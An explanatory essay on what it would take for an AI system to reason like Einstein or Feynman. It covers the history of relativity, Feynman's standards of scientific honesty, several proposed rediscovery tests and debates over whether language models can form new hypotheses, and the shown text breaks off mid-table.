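# AI that reasons like Einstein or Feynman: what would count as achieving it, and how close current systems are

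## What people mean by an AI that reasons like Einstein or Feynman

"An AI that reasons like Einstein or Feynman" is popular shorthand for a hypothetical system that could take up a hard question that nobody has settled and either answer it with real insight or admit that it does not know. People use the two physicists' names loosely, often to mean only "very clever", but the expectation combines insight with honesty about ignorance, and a system could have one without the other. Insight here means more than a correct answer. It means a new idea, principle or question that explains a problem or makes it tractable. Albert Einstein (1879–1955) is the natural emblem of insight and Richard Feynman (1918–1988) of honesty about ignorance, although both men had plenty of each.

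### Einstein and the road to relativity

In 1905, when Einstein was a 26-year-old patent examiner in Bern, physics had two well-tested ideas that did not fit together. Mechanics held that the laws of motion are the same for everyone moving steadily in a straight line, so no experiment inside a smoothly running train can reveal whether the train is moving. The theory of electricity and magnetism gave light one fixed speed but did not make clear what that speed was relative to. Most physicists supposed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but experiments had found no sign of the Earth's motion through it. Einstein took both ideas as starting assumptions and worked out what else had to change. The resulting theory, special relativity, changed how physicists understood time. If every observer measures the same speed for light, then two events that happen at once for one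 observer can happen at different times for another who is moving past, and a moving clock runs slow.

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published the central equations a year earlier, while still believing in the ether. An examiner who marked only the formulas would have struggled to tell their work apart. Einstein explained why the formulas hold, starting from an assumption that most of his colleagues would have thought absurd.

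Special relativity left out gravity. In 1907 Einstein noticed that a person in free fall does not feel his own weight, and concluded that within a small region nobody can distinguish gravity from acceleration. Physicists call this the equivalence principle. It implies that gravity should bend light, because a beam of light crossing an accelerating lift looks curved to the people inside. In a 1911 paper he calculated that the Sun should deflect a passing ray of starlight by about 0.83 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). That is roughly half the right value, because he had not yet allowed for the curvature of space. He then spent years learning the geometry of curved spaces with the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann, and in 1913 the two published a theory, but it was wrong. In November 1915 Einstein presented the correct field equations, which state how matter and energy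 curve space and time. They accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had failed to explain for half a century, and they doubled the predicted deflection of starlight. British expeditions measured the deflection during the eclipse of 1919 and found it close to the new figure.

### Feynman on not fooling oneself

Feynman shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on how light and electrons interact. People who invoke his name also expect a set of habits, which he described himself. In *Cargo Cult Science*, a commencement address at the California Institute of Technology, Feynman (1974) told of South Sea islanders who had seen wartime aircraft land with supplies and wanted them back. They copied the form perfectly, with runways, fires along the sides, and a man in a hut wearing wooden headphones, but no planes landed.

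He argued that such imitations of science lack an honesty that goes well beyond not lying. A researcher should report everything that might make the result invalid and every fact that disagrees with the theory. A finished theory should also account for something besides the facts that suggested it, as Einstein's did with Mercury and the eclipse. Feynman's underlying rule was "you must not fool yourself—and you are the easiest person to fool". His example was the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan's famous measurement was slightly off, and later measurements moved towards the true value only gradually. The physicists who made them didn't lie, but they looked harder for a mistake when a result was far from Millikan's than when it was close.

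In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, a 1981 BBC interview, Feynman traced his way of explaining things to his father, who told him that you could learn a bird's name in every language and still know nothing about the bird. When Feynman pulled his toy wagon and noticed that the ball in it seemed to roll to the back, his father said that things at rest tend to stay at rest, that people call this inertia, and that nobody knows why it is true. He then told Feynman to look again, because the ball hardly moves and the back of the wagon moves toward it. His answer included an explanation, a name and an admission of ignorance, and the boy could tell them apart.

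In the same interview, Feynman described a cousin who was struggling with algebra. Feynman saw at once that an unknown was 4, and the cousin objected that Feynman had used arithmetic. Feynman thought school had supplied rules that produce the answer for people who do not understand what they are trying to do. He also said that he held his beliefs with different degrees of certainty, was absolutely sure of none, and could "live with doubt and uncertainty and not knowing".

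### How the hope entered AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described what he called powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and to work alone on a task for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026. He repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he then expected such systems within a year or two.

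The definition emphasizes insight. It barely covers admitting ignorance, beyond saying that the system would ask for clarification where necessary. Yet the same essay contains a good argument for including it. Amodei lists missing data among the limits on what intelligence can do. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much. Chaotic systems are another example, since even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. On such questions, the best answer any person or AI can give may be that the evidence does not settle the matter.

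Honesty about ignorance entered the discussion mostly through engineers, who treated it as part of reliability, meaning how consistently a system is right across repeated attempts and varied questions. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, what would have gone wrong if language models had produced little economic value by 2030. Sutskever thought the scenario unlikely, but said that if he had to pick a cause, he would blame poor reliability, because people would still be checking every answer themselves. He compared the models to a self-driving Tesla, which looked as if it could do everything but still had a long way to go.

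He had been more specific in March of that year, in a conversation with Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript that Thompson (2023) edited as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, he called unreliability the single biggest obstacle to the models' usefulness. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him as wanting a system of which one could say that "if it doesn't know something, it says so". These remarks concern models several generations old, so they show what Sutskever wanted but not what today's systems lack. By November 2025 he was puzzled by a different gap. He told Patel, in a passage quoted in the Substack post *Ilya Sutskever Spills the Beans on AGI*, that models did very well on hard tests while their economic impact seemed far behind.

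### Four achievements that people confuse

Some disagreements about an "AI Einstein" arise because people have different achievements in mind. The most visible achievement is answering a hard question that somebody else has posed. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, startled professional Go players with move 37 of a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and some people have since held up the move as proof of machine genius. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, disagrees, calling it a straight-A student's answer to a question that the rules of Go had already set. He also expected AI to soon produce at least one mathematical proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said he would not count that as a breakthrough of Einstein's kind.

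A system that can answer such a question once may not be able to answer it every time. If it gets each step of a derivation right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will finish a 100-step derivation without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). This matters less when the result is easy to check. A system that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has a 99.5% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. If a computer can verify the answer, as with a formal proof (one written so that a machine can check every step), the wrong attempts use up only computing time, but if nobody can verify it, the user has no way to choose among the 50 answers. Einstein himself does rather badly by the standard of consistency, since he was off by a factor of two in 1911 and published a wrong theory in 1913.

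Another ability people may have in mind is recognizing when one cannot answer. For example, one system might answer 60 questions out of 100, all correctly, and decline the other 40, while a second answers all 100 and gets 80 right. The second system knows more, but someone who cannot check the answers may still prefer the first, because the second system's 20 errors look exactly like its correct answers. The preference depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which is little when one is collecting ideas to try and a great deal when one is about to build on the answer.

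The last achievement is choosing the question, which depends on what researchers call scientific taste, the ability to judge which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. Einstein himself thought to ask whether a falling man feels his weight. Wolf considers choosing the question central to science. He was an excellent student who could predict what the examiners would ask, but during his doctorate he discovered that he was a mediocre researcher who found it hard to question what he had learned. A country of geniuses would need systems willing to ask whether all the textbooks are wrong, and he feared that current trends would produce "yes-men on servers" instead. Fortune (2025) also reported his view that mastering Go is impressive but inventing it is harder.

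Amodei and Wolf both discuss the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but draw opposite lessons from it. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind the tool since the 1980s, yet about 25 years passed before anyone proposed using it to edit genes at will. Amodei takes the delay as evidence that such discoveries are limited by a shortage of ingenuity, so that many more clever researchers, human or artificial, could speed them up tenfold or more. Wolf thinks the missing step was to ask whether a familiar thing might do an entirely different job, and that being excellent at answering questions doesn't give someone that ability. They disagree about whether reaching the first achievement also brings the fourth.

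### How a language model learns, and why fluency proves little

These systems are mostly language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason in steps. A neural network of this kind is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, it processes text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words.

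The formula doesn't measure truth, so the penalty falls even when the sentence the network correctly predicts on a web page is false. In Thompson's transcript, Sutskever said that a model trained this way estimates how a random piece of internet text would continue from a given beginning, which is different from being a truthful assistant. Developers therefore add a second stage, in which people, with help from other AI systems, rate or correct the model's replies, and the developers train it towards the preferred ones. Sutskever stressed that this stage communicates the desired behaviour and teaches no new knowledge. More recently, developers have added a lot of practice on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the final answer and reward the model for getting it right.

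This explains why a well-written paragraph is weak evidence of knowledge. The training data contains millions of confident encyclopedia entries, but it may contain a particular obscure fact only once or not at all. If asked where a little-known chemist was born, the network can produce a sentence in the right form with a plausible town in it. The sentence reads the same whether or not the town is correct. If the town is wrong, the sentence has only the form of a real answer, as the islanders' wooden headphones had only the form of real headphones.

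A model's fluency may still reflect some understanding. Sutskever replied with the example of a detective novel whose last page reads "that person's name is", arguing that a network must have followed the plot to predict the next word well. He also noted that models trained only on text place red nearer to orange than to blue, without ever having seen a colour. In the interview with Patel he went further, suggesting that a good enough predictor could extrapolate from ordinary people's writing to what a person of far greater insight would say. That is a conjecture, and fluent text cannot confirm or refute it, so researchers have to test for knowledge and insight separately.

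### What kinds of evidence there are

Feynman also told a story that illustrates why testing is harder than it sounds. In his telling, a psychologist named Young tried in 1937 to train rats to go to the third door along from wherever they started, but they kept returning to the door where the food had last been. Young painted the doors alike, disguised the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell the doors apart. He finally found that they recognised the place by the sound of the floor, so he laid the corridor in sand. Feynman admired the experiment because it uncovered the clue the rats were really using. Language models can rely on a similar unintended clue when their training data or prompts contain the answers a test is meant to elicit, a problem known as contamination.

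Theoretical arguments about what such systems can or cannot discover are based on the training method itself. Exams with known answers measure how well a system answers the questions it is given and, when testers repeat them, how consistent it is, but the answers may have leaked. Questions that the system cannot answer, or that nobody can, show whether it declines or makes something up. In rediscovery experiments, researchers hide a known or invented law and see whether the system finds it. The most ambitious of these is the Einstein test, which would withhold a historical discovery such as relativity. Open problems in mathematics have no finished answer to leak, and every line of a proof can be checked, though people usually choose the problem. Open questions in the natural sciences are closer to the ones Einstein worked on, but researchers have to wait for an experiment to judge the answer,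 as they waited for an eclipse to test general relativity. So far there is little evidence about scientific taste except the judgement of experts, who disagree.

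## Proposed standards for success

Several people have proposed what an AI system would have to do before they would compare it with Einstein. Their proposals differ mainly in who chooses the question and how anyone would know the answer was right. Most present their standard as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, or for superintelligence, which would exceed those abilities.

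### The Einstein test

The most detailed proposal is *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025). It focuses on "creative and disruptive insights", meaning ideas that were absent from all human knowledge before a certain date and that changed human affairs after it. Relativity and calculus qualify, but penicillin doesn't, because it was discovered by chance. The paper also excludes discoveries made by exhaustive search, such as the periodic table. That example seems unfair to Dmitri Mendeleev, who left gaps in his table for undiscovered elements and predicted their properties.

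Two more researchers later joined the group, which published a revised procedure in May 2026. It has four steps:

1. The developers submit the system's architecture, specification and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough that the developers have not seen in advance, and assembles all the knowledge available before it. The system can train on this collection and go back to it during the test. The testers check that it has no other source of knowledge.
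3. The testers give the system the problems that scientists of the time were facing. They must avoid drawing attention to facts whose importance became clear only in hindsight.
4. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system wants the result of an experiment that was feasible at the time, they supply it. If the experiment was not feasible, the system can design its own way of doing it, and the experts have to get it carried out.

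The system works until it reports success, repeatedly gives a wrong answer, or reports that it cannot find an answer. It passes if its answer supersedes the historical discovery or is formally equivalent to it, even if the wording and mathematics differ.

Formal equivalence is a less strict pass mark than it looks. A system asked to rediscover the special relativity of 1905 would find Lorentz's equations in its source material. It could tidy them up and keep the ether, and a committee applying this criterion would have to pass it. The committee could also demand Einstein's explanation, but that would take judgement, which the formal criterion was supposed to avoid. Judgement matters even more outside physics. Benrimoh and colleagues confined their first version to physics and mathematics because equivalence is easier to prove there. The revision also gives evolution as an example of the intended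 kind of breakthrough, and Darwin's theory had no central equation to compare.

The rule about experiments is also hard to apply. Suppose a system with data up to 1911 arrives at Einstein's early figure for the bending of starlight, which was half the correct value, and asks for a measurement. Astronomers of the time had the equipment, and expeditions set out for the eclipses of 1912 and 1914, but rain ruined one attempt and the outbreak of war ruined another. If the experts provide the 1919 result, the system learns that it is wrong by a factor of two, a clue Einstein did not have while working on the theory. If they refuse, they break their own rule. The 2025 version partly fixes this by letting the experts refuse any experiment that costs far more than the original discovery required.

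Letting the system declare failure brings in some of the honesty that people associate with Feynman. Benrimoh and colleagues want the system to have something like a researcher's intuition about whether more effort is worthwhile, and they say the testers should not even give the impression that an answer exists. Yet the test counts a frank "I could not solve this" as a failure, just like a wrong theory asserted with confidence. Every problem in the test has a solution, so a system that never gave up would lose nothing by persisting. A committee could fix this by including questions that the evidence of the period could not settle. In 1900, for example, nobody could have worked out what keeps the Sun shining, because the answer depends on nuclear fusion. A system would lose marks for making up a confident explanation and gain them for saying what was missing.

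In a prospective version of the test, a system gets everything known today and has to produce a new breakthrough in a chosen field, ideally after passing the historical test. The 2025 paper suggests starting with mathematics and physics, where people can verify solutions, and then trying political or biomedical problems that may have more than one good answer. Leaked answers would not be a problem, but judging would be slow and expensive. The group argues for doing the historical test first because it considers past success the best predictor of future success. This argument is reasonable but limited, because a physicist in 1905 could make a lot of progress with pencil and paper, which is less true in fields that lack data, like particle physics in Amodei's example.

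### Hassabis and the moving cutoff

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, made a looser form of the idea famous. In a January 2025 interview, he asked whether a system could have come up with relativity using the information Einstein had, and said he had always treated the ability to invent hypotheses as a benchmark for AGI. In July 2022, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had instead proposed checking whether a system reached human level on thousands, perhaps eventually millions, of varied tasks.

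That July, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis suggested a "back test" in which a system would get everything written up to 1900 and have to produce both special and general relativity. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview published early that year, the cutoff is 1910 and the goal is general relativity alone. Hassabis said there that current systems clearly could not do it. By February 2026 he had moved the cutoff to 1911. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him, in translation, as saying that if a system could derive general relativity under those conditions, "that would be AGI". Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes another variant, which limits the system to physics from before 1905 and sets special relativity as the goal, and mentions a hobbyist who has tried it.

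These cutoffs create very different tests. A system whose knowledge stops at 1911 already has special relativity and the equivalence principle. It may also have Einstein's 1911 calculation of how far the Sun bends starlight, depending on whether "up to 1911" includes that year. It therefore starts with what many people would call his best idea. Some historical evidence suggests that others could have worked out the rest. David Hilbert, one of the greatest mathematicians of the time, heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in the summer of 1915 and was close to the same field equations by November.

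However, good physicists also reached different theories from the same starting material. In 1912 and 1913, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström used special relativity to build a consistent theory of gravity in which gravity does not bend light. Einstein needed four more years after 1911 to complete general relativity. Passing with a 1911 cutoff would therefore still be a major feat, but it would only show that a system can develop a deep principle. Testing whether it can find one calls for a 1900 cutoff.

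The one-sentence version of the test, from February 2026, also leaves out much of what Hassabis had asked for in July 2025. He had wanted a system to achieve several such feats in more than one domain, with world experts checking the result and the system explaining its workings. He had also wanted it to be consistent, and suggested testing it on tens of thousands of tasks that humans can do, then giving a few hundred leading experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. A system that derived general relativity but failed at elementary arithmetic would pass the 2026 version but not the 2025 one.

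Hassabis's other two examples of invention concern choosing what to work on. One is to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. Loukides (2017), in *Can AI create a new game?*, had already challenged researchers to build a program that could invent a game as interesting as chess or Go. Hassabis said in July 2025 that existing systems could not turn such a vague instruction into a tractable problem. A computer could help to judge a new game, for instance by having programs of different strengths play each other to see whether added skill keeps improving a player's results. But it could not show that people would want to play the game for centuries, as they have played Go.

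The other example is to pose a conjecture of the quality of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 proposal about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. In Hassabis and Manyika's interview, Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, much harder than solving a difficult problem. A program can easily generate mathematical statements that look true, so the difficulty lies in finding ones that matter, and Hassabis would rely on mathematicians to agree on which ones do. That agreement could take a long time. Hilbert put Riemann's conjecture on his list of problems for the new century in 1900, 41 years after Riemann published it.

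The distinction between posing and solving problems already affects how people judge AI results. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Greek news site NewsNowGR called this a huge milestone but argued that it did not meet the Einstein test. It quoted the view that AI systems can now find an answer once somebody else has set up the problem and shown them where to look, but that people still decide which problems are worth setting up.

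### Wolf's B student

Wolf thinks tests with known answers reward the wrong ability, however hard they are. He would rather have a B student who notices and questions what everyone else missed than an A+ student who can answer everything. Once someone has asked the question, he says, "often the answer is quite obvious" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*). He suggests measuring whether a model can challenge what its training data taught it, take bold counterfactual approaches, make general proposals from tiny hints, and ask non-obvious questions that open new lines of research. His example is Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre against almost everything he had read.

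The label is a little misleading. Wolf mentions that Einstein failed his first attempt at the entrance exam for the Zurich polytechnic, but Einstein was 16, about two years younger than the usual applicant, and did very well in mathematics and physics. He was an excellent student in the subjects he cared about.

A bigger problem is that most of the four abilities are easy to imitate. Physics departments regularly get letters from people who challenge relativity, take bold counterfactual approaches and build general theories on tiny hints, and almost all of these letters are wrong. A language model could write a thousand of them in an afternoon, so the test would need a way to identify any good ones.

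Wolf suggests, although he calls it an open question, that testers could take a recent discovery from after a model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which no text enters its training data) and see whether the model starts asking the questions that led to it. Testers would know which questions had turned out to matter, and they could use an ordinary model without having to reconstruct the body of text available in 1905. But the model may have read talks, early drafts or grant proposals that hinted at the discovery before it was announced. There would also be few discoveries to use. Wolf estimates that real paradigm shifts happen only once or twice a year, and it can take much longer for people to agree on which ones they were.

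Wolf's proposal comes closest to Feynman's habit of distrusting his own beliefs, but it doesn't require a model to distinguish well-founded doubts from those it made up because the test rewards doubting.

### Quantum gravity, with an explanation

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, whether a future model he called GPT-8 would count as AGI if it figured out quantum gravity and could explain its thinking. Quantum gravity is the missing theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. Deutsch answered "I think it would, yes", according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

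According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed on the condition that the model could explain why it picked that problem as well as how it solved it. He doesn't think general intelligence can be tested for the way software is tested. In his view, we know that people have it because we can tell the story of how they chose their problems, guessed at explanations and criticized their guesses. On this view, a model that solved quantum gravity because an OpenAI employee asked it to would lack what matters most, its own reason for choosing the problem.

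A model's own account of its reasoning is weak evidence because it could be fluent but false. Testers would have to compare the account with records of what the system did, including its abandoned attempts.

The theory itself might be even harder to check. Physicists expect the quantum effects of gravity to become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. They could still come to trust a new theory if it predicted something measurable at ordinary energies, or explained numbers that they now have to take from experiment. If it did neither, the best answer a model could give might be that the available evidence can't settle the matter, and that answer would fail Altman's test.

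### Objections to testing by rediscovery

NewsNowGR reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google DeepMind, objected that Hassabis's test defines superintelligence, because Einstein was an extreme exception and a machine that matched him would be far beyond general human intelligence. But in Hassabis and Manyika's interview, Hassabis bases his definition of AGI on the human brain, which he says is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. He says we won't know we have built a fully general system until it can match everything that the brain's architecture can do. That would include developing general relativity, since Einstein did it with a human brain.

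But no single brain has ever done everything on that list. A system that met Hassabis's definition would combine the abilities of the best physicists, composers and novelists. That is hard to call anything but superhuman, so Musk seems to be right about the label. Benrimoh and colleagues would agree with him, since the first version of their paper presented the Einstein test as a way to find candidates for superintelligence. The label matters for forecasting when AGI will arrive, but it makes little difference to whether a system can reason like Einstein.

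Almost no human would pass such a test either, since physicists all over Europe could read the same journals as Einstein in 1905 and hardly any came close to his results. A failure therefore shows very little, as Benrimoh and colleagues accept. They add that a system that failed with the limited data of the past might still succeed with today's. They suggest giving partial credit, for example for how close a system gets to the correct value of a physical quantity.

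Marking predictions by their numerical accuracy could give credit to someone who lacked the idea being tested. Einstein's 1911 figure for the bending of starlight would earn about half marks, because it was about half the correct value. The German astronomer Johann von Soldner had calculated almost the same figure more than a century earlier by treating light as a stream of particles that fall under Newton's gravity, so he would get the same marks without having had Einstein's idea.

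One success could also be luck. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of stumbling on the right theory in any one run, which is generous for general relativity. In 100 runs it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If it must make five different breakthroughs with one run at each, the chance of getting all five by luck is one in ten billion. With 100 runs at each, the chance rises to about 10% (0.63^5). Hassabis wants several successes, and Benrimoh and colleagues would call one remarkable and five or ten extraordinary, but such counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the system made. The system also has to commit to one answer per run. Otherwise it could list a thousand theories and rely on examiners who already know the right one to pick it out, which nobody could have done for Einstein in 1905.

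The hardest problem to avoid is that the question can give away the answer. Both versions of the protocol include explaining time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, as an example of an unsolved problem to give a system with pre-1905 knowledge. But nobody had observed a moving clock running slow in 1905. A few theorists had noticed something like it in their equations, and the first direct experimental evidence came in the 1930s. Asking a system to explain time dilation therefore tells it that moving clocks run slow, which is one of the strangest conclusions of the theory it is supposed to discover.

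Benrimoh and colleagues propose that historians of science reconstruct the questions discoverers were asking before they knew what they would find. This could work fairly well for special relativity, because the puzzle about light and the ether was already common knowledge. It works less well for general relativity, because thinking to ask what a falling man feels was a large part of the discovery. Examiners could instead give the system no question and see what it chose to work on, but it might take a very long time to choose gravity.

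The table compares the standards as their authors stated them.

| Standard | What it demands | Does it test honesty about ignorance? | Can anyone run it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein test, historical version | An answer equivalent to a past breakthrough, or better, using only earlier knowledge | Partly: a system can declare failure, but this scores no better than a wrong answer | Only roughly: it needs clean historical data, and nobody has fixed the detailed rules |
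| Einstein test, prospective version | A new breakthrough in a chosen field, using today's knowledge | No rule for scoring it | Yes, but a verdict could take years |
| Relativity after a cutoff between 1900 and 1911 | Special relativity, general relativity or both, depending on the cutoff | No | Only roughly, for the same reasons as the historical Einstein test |
| A new game as deep as Go | A game that people find deep and elegant | No | Yes, but people would have to play it for a long time |
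| A great new conjecture | A question that mathematicians agree is important | No | Yes, but agreement could take decades |
| The B student | Challenging accepted knowledge and asking fruitful new questions | Indirectly, through doubt about what the model has learned | In part, using discoveries made after a model's knowledge cutoff |
| Quantum gravity, with an explanation | A correct theory, with an account of why the system chose the problem and how it solved it | No | Anyone can pose the question, but experiments may be unable to check the answer |

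## Arguments about whether current methods can produce such insight

Most of these tests are slow or impractical, so researchers also argue from how the systems work. Sceptics name something they think training cannot supply, such as bodily experience or independence from received opinion. Optimists answer that a machine can try far more ideas than a person and keep the ones that succeed. Either kind of argument may apply to every possible language model or only to current ones, and its supporters do not always say which.

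### Einstein's jump

In 1952 Einstein drew a diagram of scientific discovery for his friend Maurice Solovine. It shows sense experience at the bottom and a theory's axioms, or basic assumptions, at the top. Logic leads down from the axioms to particular statements, which a scientist can compare with experience. Einstein thought no logical path leads up from experience to the axioms, so the scientist has to jump to them.

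In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't produce such insight. He draws on a distinction between deduction, induction and abduction that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained with a bag of beans. If all the beans in a bag are white and a handful came from that bag, you can deduce that the handful is white. If you draw several handfuls and they are all white, you might conclude by induction that the whole bag is white. If you find white beans on a table next to a bag of white beans, you might guess that they came from the bag. This is abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain the facts. The guess may be wrong, but Peirce thought that only abduction introduces new ideas.

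Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. Using general relativity as his test case, he first argues against the theory, associated with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is a form of data compression. Newton's law, for example, compresses centuries of planetary observations into a short formula. By 1907, that formula left almost nothing unexplained. The one known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 seconds of arc per century, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan. A program that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had little error left to reduce, and it could have removed the rest by adding Vulcan.

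This is a good argument against a program that fits equations to planetary positions, but a language model learns from text, which contains physicists' puzzles as well as their measurements. One puzzle concerned the two kinds of mass in Newton's theory. Inertial mass measures how hard an object is to accelerate, and gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments had shown that the two were equal to within about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory didn't explain why. A theory with one quantity in place of two would be a compression. Zahavy anticipates this reply and says that such simplicity is visible only in retrospect, because Einstein had to work through much more complicated mathematics to reach it. That makes the search hard but not impossible for a system that looks for simple theories.

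Einstein also had a contradiction to work on, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity does not allow. Zahavy accepts that an AI could flag a conflict between two theories, much as it finds a bug in a program, but he thinks finding the fix is a different task. He also accepts that a modern language model, given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, could plausibly derive general relativity. His argument therefore depends on how Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle.

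Zahavy argues that Einstein's insight came from his bodily experience. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity. Zahavy says physics had no language for this idea, so Einstein had to rely on what weight and acceleration feel like. Zahavy calls this "manipulative abduction", a term from the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he concedes that language models can manage ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease.

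Newton's mechanics already predicted what the physicist in Einstein's lift would see. According to a corollary in his *Principia* (1687), bodies accelerated equally in the same direction move among themselves as if nothing were accelerating them. Einstein added the claim that no experiment, including one with light, could tell the two situations apart. The feeling of falling may have made him take the idea seriously, but he can't have learned from it what light would do, because nobody can feel light bend.

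### Is a body necessary?

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a public reply to Zahavy in which a critic named Zheng-Xin points out that Feynman later found another route to general relativity. Feynman treated gravity as a force carried by a particle, the graviton, and asked what properties the particle must have. Physicists classify particles by a quantity called spin. A spin-1 particle would make masses repel each other, and a spin-0 particle would give a theory like Nordström's, in which gravity does not bend light. The simplest remaining option is spin 2, which leads to Einstein's equations. However, the derivation relies on quantum field theory, which didn't exist in 1915, and Feynman knew the answer he was aiming for. This shows that the theory can be reached without imagining a fall, but not that anyone could have discovered it that way at the time.

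Balani and Panda add the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete amounts, though nothing in his experience felt like that. They also claim that he had no relevant data to compress, which is doubtful because he had already found a formula that fitted measurements of the radiation. They argue that AI is missing some physical consequence of being wrong, rather than a body, and that this consequence would force a system to give up a rule. A language model with fixed weights, they argue, faces no such consequence when it answers. A system that can't continue until a checker accepts its work does seem to face one, though, so engineers may be able to add this too.

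In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) thinks that a body may be only one way to reach a new hypothesis, since a good diagram can reveal a hidden similarity just as a physical sensation can. His evidence is a single episode in which a model that could process images was given a figure from work on the lasting displacement that gravitational waves leave behind. The model proposed that the central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then checked the equivalence. Farmer rightly says that one genuine case would refute the claim that models can never do this, but would not show how often they succeed. The account of the episode is his own, and he has only proposed the benchmark that would test the idea more widely.

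Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump, but he concludes only that current ones could not have invented general relativity. He recommends connecting them to simulated worlds, so his argument is about a missing component. His argument would fail if a model trained only on text from before 1907 proposed the equivalence principle without being led to it. Smaller tests may be possible sooner. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) proposes measuring how often a model falls back on a default answer that the evidence has ruled out. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes four routes to new mathematics, and a model might be able to take only some of them.

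Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made a broader version of the objection for years. In a podcast interview reported in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he dismissed Amodei's country of geniuses as nonsense and said that just making language models larger would not produce human-level AI. He said these models have enormous memory and retrieval abilities but do not invent new solutions. He also said that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than a typical model gets from its training text, which is about 30 trillion fragments of words and would take a person some 400,000 years to read. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he called language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence because they lack an understanding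 of the physical world.

The comparison with the child measures only the quantity of data, and much of what reaches the eye is repetitive. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight in infancy, became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on optics. His case shows that physics does not require a huge stream of visual data, though he had a lifetime of touch and movement, so it does not show that a body is unnecessary. A single correct solution that was not in the training data would refute LeCun's claim about retrieval. His claim about size is harder to test because developers no longer rely on size alone.

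In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that AI lacks a community of colleagues. He notes that people credited BACON, an early discovery program, with finding Kepler's laws of planetary motion, although its users had given it data that already fitted them. Scientists must first agree on what counts as data and what is noise, and Collins says they do this as members of a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, such as games with fixed rules. His argument would be much weaker if researchers in some field adopted a concept that an AI system had introduced and found that they needed it. His argument also leaves open whether an AI system could join such a community.

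### New laws and new frameworks

*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI has contributed to physics, leaving aside the question of embodiment. It sorts discoveries into three rough categories.

| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
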